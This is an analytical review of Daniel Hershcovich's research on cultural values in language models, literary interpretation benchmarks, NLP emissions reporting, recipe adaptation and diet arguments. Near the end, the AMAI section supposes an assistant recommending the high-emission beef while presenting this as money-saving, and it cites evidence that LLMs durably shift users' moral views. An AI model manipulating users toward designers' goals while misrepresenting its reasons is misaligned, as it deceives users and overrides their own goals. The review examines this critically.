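The evidence that models give American answers even about other countries is weaker. The correlation between ChatGPT's 2023 answers about each country, in English, and Hofstede's American scores is 0.71 for China, as high as for its answers about Americans, but 0.37 for Spain, 0.20 for Germany and −0.41 for Japan. The study's own scores therefore fit Hershcovich's statement for China but hardly at all for the other three countries, and even the Chinese figure is based on six data points, with the constants set to zero.

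Tao and colleagues found that naming a country in the prompt brought the more recent GPT models closer to local values for 71–81% of countries. But when Luther and Brown asked eight models to answer as France, all eight ended up closer to the United States than to France.

Asseri and Asseri avoided the constants by measuring how one model's scores changed when an American persona became a Saudi one. The model, JEV, returns a probability for each answer option instead of writing text. Along the direction of the difference between the two countries' published scores, the change was 87% as large as that difference in English and 62% as large in Arabic, so JEV did not simply give American answers for both personas. English flattened the national difference less than Arabic did, the opposite of what Cao and colleagues had suggested, though JEV is an unusual model trained mainly on English. JEV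 also got one dimension backwards, giving its Saudi personas a lower long-term orientation than its American ones.

"Promotes" implies that users adopt these values, which surveys of models cannot show. The closest evidence is about writing style. In an experiment by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), which Hershcovich cites in his latest work, AI suggestions shifted Indian participants' writing towards Western styles.

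#### Public models

As a remedy, Hershcovich suggested local language models, such as a Nordic model that the Swedish research institute RISE was developing with partners. He said OpenAI had "no secret technology", only a large capacity, and he thought public initiatives would be able to match it "down the road".

He was right that OpenAI's lead did not depend on a secret, since several other companies have built models of similar strength. But as of late 2026 no public initiative has done so. The strongest models come from American companies and the best open ones from Chinese companies. He gave no date, so the forecast could still come true.

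A public model would not need to match OpenAI's to reflect local values better. But Luther and Brown say that training models for a particular culture has had limited results in Sweden and Japan, and Haslett and colleagues' tests of Chinese models show that a model built in a country does not automatically reflect its people's values.

### The trouble with national averages

All of these studies treat a country's values as a set of average answers. In 2022, Hershcovich and his co-authors warned against treating large groups, such as all Spanish speakers, as homogeneous. The ChatGPT study did something close to that a year later, although it acknowledged that language is an imperfect stand-in for culture.

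Averages can make a language model look better than it is, because a model may get a country's average survey answer roughly right while understating how much people there differ. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) asked models to predict the survey answers of individual people in 12 countries from short descriptions of them. The spread (standard deviation) of GPT-4o's answers was only 58% of that of the real answers. The most accurate model, which Ziaei had trained further on survey data, kept half the spread overall but only 11% for Nigeria, where its predictions were nearly the same for everyone.

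The answers also depend on how researchers ask. Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, had GPT-4o answer yes-or-no style questions as someone from China would. Its similarity to real Chinese answers was 0.60 when it picked an option outright and 0.68 when it reasoned first, though the margins of error overlap. When the team asked for an editorial, a radio answer or a blog post, they could not assign 40% of the responses to either option. Surveys are worst at capturing these open-ended answers, which are closer to ordinary use because people rarely give a chatbot a questionnaire.

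Hershcovich has since taken up the criticism himself. In the September 2026 paper *From annotation to reasoning* (Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen), he and two colleagues from Nordic studies cite *Culture Is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) when they question whether a national label is enough to describe a population or an individual speaker. They still consider surveys useful for revealing whether a model systematically favours certain answers, but a survey cannot show whether the model understands a proverb used ironically.

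### From values to interpretation

The 2026 paper proposes measuring "interpretive depth", meaning how well a model explains an expression in context, supports its reading with evidence, considers alternatives and responds to criticism. It uses literature as the testing ground because literary scholars often disagree about what a passage means but still recognise one another's arguments as good.

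Their example comes from "The Supper at Elsinore", a story by the Danish writer Karen Blixen. The elderly Madam Bæk reaches Copenhagen after a hard winter journey, and the narrator compares her arrival to entering the "new Jerusalem", the heavenly city of the Book of Revelation. The streets are ordinary, without the biblical gold and precious stones. The image can be read as a reference to her failing health and approaching death, or as gentle comedy in which she inspects heaven as practically as she inspects Copenhagen.

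A benchmark with one correct answer would miss differences in how well readings are supported. A scholar who prefers the comic reading can still judge the reading about death well supported if it draws on the details of her health and explains why the streets are so plain. The same scholar could mark down a comic reading that only asserts that the passage is funny, despite agreeing with it. Any scholar should reject a reading that depends on golden streets in Copenhagen, because the story has none.

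Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen therefore want experts to judge three things separately in each response: whether it contains errors such as invented evidence, how well it connects the evidence to the interpretation, and how plausible the interpretation is. They would keep each expert's scores and reasons instead of averaging the scores. Experts would also challenge the model to test whether it revises a weak reading but defends a sound one. ChatGPT would have failed that test in 2023, when its answers about interesting work shifted.

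A model may simply repeat commentary on famous works from its training text, so the paper suggests using less familiar works and comparing what a model does with a single passage, with the full text, and with retrieved sources.

The Independent Research Fund Denmark granted DKK 7,199,998 in 2025 to the project CuRe (Cultural Reasoning for Responsible Language Model Development), according to the University of Copenhagen's *Can AI understand culture, biology and irony?*. Hershcovich and Jens Bjerring-Hansen lead the project, which has partners at UC Berkeley and McGill. It aims to build benchmarks from literary scholars' annotations, test language models on irony, perspective and cultural references, and improve how the models handle underrepresented languages such as Danish.

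The paper contains no new data. Its main assumption is that experts who disagree about a reading can still agree on how well someone has argued for it. This is familiar from literary practice, but the authors accept that its reliability for evaluating models needs testing. Project Debater's annotators often disagreed even about what counted as a relevant claim, and the quality of a literary argument is much harder to judge.

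## Climate, food and changing behaviour

Hershcovich has also studied the environmental impact of NLP. Training a language model uses electricity, and the resulting emissions depend on how long the computers run, how much power they draw and how the local grid generates it. In *Towards Climate Awareness in NLP Research*, Hershcovich, Bingler and colleagues (2022) found that researchers rarely publish this information.

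### Reporting emissions

The team searched deep-learning papers from NLP conferences between 2016 and 2022 for mentions of a publicly available model, training time, energy use, the location of the computers, and emissions. A public model counts because other researchers can reuse it instead of training their own. These mentions became more common but stayed rare. The share of papers with a public model, for instance, rose from about 1% in 2017 to just over 4% in 2022.

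An automatic search misses unusual wording, so the team also read 100 randomly chosen papers from a 2021 conference, counting borderline cases in the papers' favour. Training time appeared in 28 of them, a public model in 13 and a location in three. None reported energy use or emissions, though a sample of 100 could easily miss something found in only 2% of papers.

As a remedy, the team designed a "climate performance model card", a form for researchers to publish with their work. The short version asks whether the model is public, how long the final training run took, how long all the experiments took, how much power the hardware draws, and where it is. The longer version adds the carbon intensity of the local electricity, the emissions from the final training run, from all experiments and from a single use of the model, any expected benefit to the environment, and comments. The main calculation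 is simple:

emissions (g) = computing time (hours) × power (kW) × emissions per kWh (g)

Hershcovich used the card himself later that year. In *A Dataset of Sustainable Diet Arguments on Twitter*, Hansen and Hershcovich (2022) report that experiments with one model took 4,228 seconds at 333 watts in Denmark and emitted 39 grams. That is about 100 grams per kWh. They report 3.5 grams for a second model, which took 456 seconds at 28 watts. At the same carbon intensity, it would have emitted about 0.35 grams, so the published figure looks ten times too high. The amounts are trivial, but readers can spot the apparent error only because the card includes time and power as well as total emissions.

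It is unclear whether the practice has since become common. The two clear examples come from the card's designers. One is the paper with Hansen, and the other is a card for the climate-text model ClimateBERT that illustrated the original proposal. Researchers have little reason to fill in a voluntary form. Hershcovich and colleagues left incentives to future work and advised against using the card to judge the quality of research, partly because that would penalise people with older, less efficient hardware. They also worried that mandatory reporting without checks could become greenwashing.

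Their larger complaint about "green" NLP was that it concentrated on efficiency. An efficient model still causes emissions, so they wanted researchers to also look for uses of language technology that help the environment. They conceded that awareness of a problem does not necessarily change people's behaviour. Hershcovich's work on food faces the same difficulty, since many people keep eating meat even though they know that eating less of it would help the climate.

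### Adapting recipes

People are more likely to cook a dish if the recipe suits their kitchen and habits. Cao, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Adaptation of Recipes*, asked whether software could rewrite Chinese recipes for English-speaking cooks and vice versa. Their aim was cultural rather than environmental, but Hershcovich later made recipe adaptation part of his plans for changing diets.

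Adapting a Chinese recipe for English-speaking readers may even mean changing the dish's name. The name of one Sichuan dish means "husband and wife lung slices", which an English menu might render as "Sliced Beef in Chili Sauce". Chinese recipes often leave amounts to the cook's experience, while American ones give measurements in cups and inches. Chinese recipes also use the stovetop more and the oven less.

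To check whether such differences appear across whole collections of recipes, the team represented Chinese and English cooking words as points in a shared space, where words used in similar contexts lie close together. For 68 of 100 common Chinese words, the correct translation was among the five nearest English words. Some of the wrong matches were still related in cooking terms. The neighbours of "tofu" included ham, sausage and bacon, and the nearest word to "steam" was "bake".

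The dataset draws on more than two million English recipes and 1.5 million Chinese ones. No list of matching recipes existed, so the team assumed that recipes with the same title describe the same dish. They machine-translated the Chinese titles, scored their similarity to the English titles, and kept up to ten close matches for each recipe. This gave roughly 44,000 source recipes in each direction, many with several counterparts. For the final test, six native Chinese speakers who knew both styles of cooking adapted 25 Chinese and 41 English recipes by hand, and three members of the team corrected the results.

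The systems included an ordinary translation model, the same model after further training on the matched recipes, mT5 with similar training, and a search method that returned an existing recipe. The team also tried general-purpose language models without training them on recipes, including GPT-4 and the Chinese-English model ChatGLM2.

#### A soup in five versions

One of the Chinese recipes is for sweet red bean soup.

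| Version | Ingredients | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese original | "Moderate" amounts of red beans, rice wine and unpeeled ginger | Soak the beans in the wine for 8 hours, boil, simmer for 30 minutes |
| Human adaptation | 2 cups adzuki beans, ½ cup sugar, 1 inch ginger | Soak in water for 8 hours, drain, boil in 6 cups of water, simmer for 30 minutes |
| Translation model | Red beans, rice wine, "leather ginger" | Soak "Chrysotile" and the beans in the wine for 8 hours, boil for 30 minutes |
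| Translation model with recipe training | Kidney beans (listed twice), tomatoes, beef broth, onion, herbs | Fry the onion, add the rest, simmer for 30 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 1 cup adzuki beans, ¼ cup rice wine or dry sherry, 1 inch unpeeled ginger | Soak the beans in the wine for 8 hours, boil, simmer for 30 minutes |

Chrysotile is a kind of asbestos. The further training removed such errors, but the resulting recipe was for a different soup. GPT-4 stayed closest to the original, and Cao and colleagues praise it for giving amounts and suggesting sherry as a substitute.

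As written, though, GPT-4's recipe would not make soup. A quarter of a cup of wine cannot cover a cup of dried beans, and no step adds water. The Chinese original does not mention water either, but a cook can read "moderate" as enough liquid to make soup. GPT-4 replaced "moderate" with a specific amount that is too small, and someone who only reads the recipe could easily miss the problem.

#### Results in each direction

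The general-purpose models beat the specially trained ones in both human and automatic evaluation. GPT-4 did very well at adapting recipes from Chinese into English but fell short of the human versions from English into Chinese. In that direction, ChatGLM2 wrote better Chinese than GPT-4 and preserved the meaning better, although GPT-4 was good at fitting a dish to Chinese cooking.

Cao and colleagues see this as further evidence that GPT-4 leans towards English-speaking culture. However, the human writing used for comparison may explain some of the gap. The volunteers were all native Chinese speakers, so they had an advantage when writing for Chinese cooks that they lacked when writing for Americans.

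Automatic scores agreed only weakly or moderately with human judgements, and for most scores the agreement was weakest on cultural fit, the focus of the study. The team also compared AMR graphs, the meaning representations from Hershcovich's legal work. Those scores did not correlate significantly with human judgements, possibly because the parser made mistakes such as treating the verbs "oil" and "grease" as objects.

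Later work drew on existing recipes. *Bridging Cultures in the Kitchen* (2024), by Hu, Maistro and Hershcovich, introduced a test for systems that search the target culture's own recipes for a counterpart. Because people have presumably cooked these recipes, this approach should avoid errors such as soups without water. *Culinary Crossroads* (2025), which Hershcovich co-wrote, combines search with rewriting and tells the model to make each new Spanish version different from the earlier ones.

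### Arguments for eating differently

Hershcovich had meanwhile returned to argument mining, which he had worked on in Project Debater. Hansen and Hershcovich wanted to find arguments that might persuade people to eat less meat, including cultural and personal arguments that official dietary advice leaves out. They collected 31,840 English tweets and paid crowdworkers to label 597 of them against five statements, such as "Plant-based food should be encouraged". The workers marked each tweet's stance, claims and evidence. The evidence labels included two new types, unsourced facts and the writer's own values.

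Agreement was fair on whether a tweet contained a claim (a kappa of 0.47) but poor on evidence and its type (0.15). IBM's Debater software had an F-score of 0.57 on finding claims, where random guessing scored 0.50, and did slightly worse than guessing on evidence. A general search model scored highest on both tasks, with 0.67 for claims and 0.64 for evidence, but the researchers had used the same model to select more than half of the tweets, so they warn readers to treat its scores with great scepticism.

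The University of Copenhagen's press release, *Nuggets mined from thousands of tweets can persuade us* (2023), makes stronger claims than the paper. In it, Hershcovich calls the work a "proof of concept" and says the prototype proves that the method works. The release describes an analysis of 30,000 tweets, but the labels came from 597. Hershcovich also suggests that public agencies may need a more personal approach, because people on Twitter share experiences and stories much more often than expert information. But what people post is not necessarily what persuades them. The paper cites older research that found anecdotes persuasive, but its own data cannot test whether they are.

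Hansen and Hershcovich write that "the end will justify the means". In context, they are defending the use of any kind of argument that works, whether or not it mentions the climate. The phrase is still awkward in research on persuasion, although they warn in the same paper that others could use the technology to manipulate people.

### Turning alignment around

AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean making a system do what people want. In August 2024 Hershcovich gave a workshop talk, *Reversing the Alignment Paradigm*, about language models shaping people's norms, behaviour and attitudes. Two months later, the slides *How can we use AI Language Models for Personalized Guidance and Nutrition?* (Rasmussen, Hershcovich and colleagues, 2024) similarly proposed aligning "Humans + AI" with a goal, rather than thinking only about aligning AI with humans.

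They start from the premise that people change when they use AI, whether or not anyone intends it. *Human Alignment*, a study of a cooperative word game, gives this some support, since players talked about themselves more when their partner was a language model than when it was a person. If some influence is unavoidable, designers cannot claim to be neutral by ignoring it. But that does not settle whether designers should use this influence on purpose, because accidentally changing how people phrase things is very different from campaigning to change their diet.

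The slides describe a personal assistant that would combine adapted recipes with arguments suited to the user. Jonathan Sigh Musso had already developed one part as a student project, using OpenAI's models to make recipes vegan. In one example, tofu replaced the chicken in a stir-fry and soy sauce replaced the fish sauce. Musso collected 1,800 responses to such recipes in English and Danish, and the slides list cooking the dishes as a possible next step.

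The slides also list risks, including biased advice and influence over people's decisions, and include the question of who should decide on the goal. The possible answers are the same groups as in Hershcovich's 2023 talk on culture, from researchers to regulators, with no choice made among them. He does not appear to have taken a public position on AI regulation or the wider risks of AI.

### AMAI

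Hershcovich is now trying to build such an assistant. The project, AMAI (Aligning Multi-Agent Interactions for Sustainable Food Behavior), runs from 2026 to 2028 and focuses on household food waste. In November 2025, Hershcovich (2025) advertised a two-year postdoctoral job on the subject, starting in March 2026.

The planned multilingual phone app would track the food in a household, identify what is about to spoil, and suggest recipes or other actions each day. It would estimate environmental impact and write persuasive messages based on the user's values and likely behaviour. It is meant to serve long-term values as well as momentary preferences. For example, someone who wants to waste less may still feel like ordering a pizza when the spinach at home is about to spoil, and an assistant that followed only that preference would help order the pizza.

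Between 20 and 30 households will use the app in a year-long study, which will measure changes in behaviour, emissions and trust. The project has not announced any results.

A study of this size could show much about how people use the assistant, including when they ignore it and whether they lose interest after the first month, but it could detect only a large effect on waste. If 30 households were split evenly between the assistant and a simple waste diary, the true difference in waste would need to be about one standard deviation to give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the standard deviation were half of average waste, the assistant would have to cut waste by about half. Comparing each household with its own past could reveal smaller changes, but it would be hard to separate the assistant's effect from the effects of the seasons or of taking part in a study.

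#### Whose goals?

AMAI lets users define their own sustainability goals, and the balance between persuasion and autonomy is one of the project's research questions. This addresses the objection that the assistant would persuade people to pursue goals its designers favour. Hershcovich's earlier plans give grounds for that objection. In the abstract for the October 2024 session, Rasmussen, Musso and colleagues (2024) said they wanted to "promote adherence to plant-based diets", a goal many users would not choose.

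The answer is fairly good, though limited. Few people want to throw away food they have paid for, so reducing waste is much less controversial than giving up meat. Asking an app for help with that is similar to asking a friend to keep reminding you.

But users' goals may conflict with the project's measure of success. Someone who joins to save money might have cheap minced beef and expensive raspberries, both about to spoil. Using the raspberries would save more money, but the beef has higher emissions. An assistant designed to reduce emissions might recommend using the beef and present this as a way to save money. Letting users set goals protects them only if the assistant also follows those goals in such cases.

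*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* tested whether language models can change people's moral views. In two pre-registered experiments with 15,985 exchanges in total, people talked to a model built around either moral duties or producing the best consequences. Their moral views moved towards the approach their model was built around. The effect had weakened only slightly two weeks later, and it carried over to their opinions on social and political policies.

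This supports Hershcovich's premise that conversations with a model can change people for longer than the conversation lasts. It supports the objection at least as much, because the designers chose the principles and the users moved towards them. The experiments measured opinions rather than what people did at home, and two weeks is much shorter than AMAI's planned year, so they are weak evidence on whether an app can reduce waste. They suggest that AMAI should also track attitudes its users never asked to change, such as their views on eating meat. If those views moved towards the designers' own, user-defined goals would not have been enough to protect autonomy. However, a modest shift would be easy to miss with 20 to 30 households.
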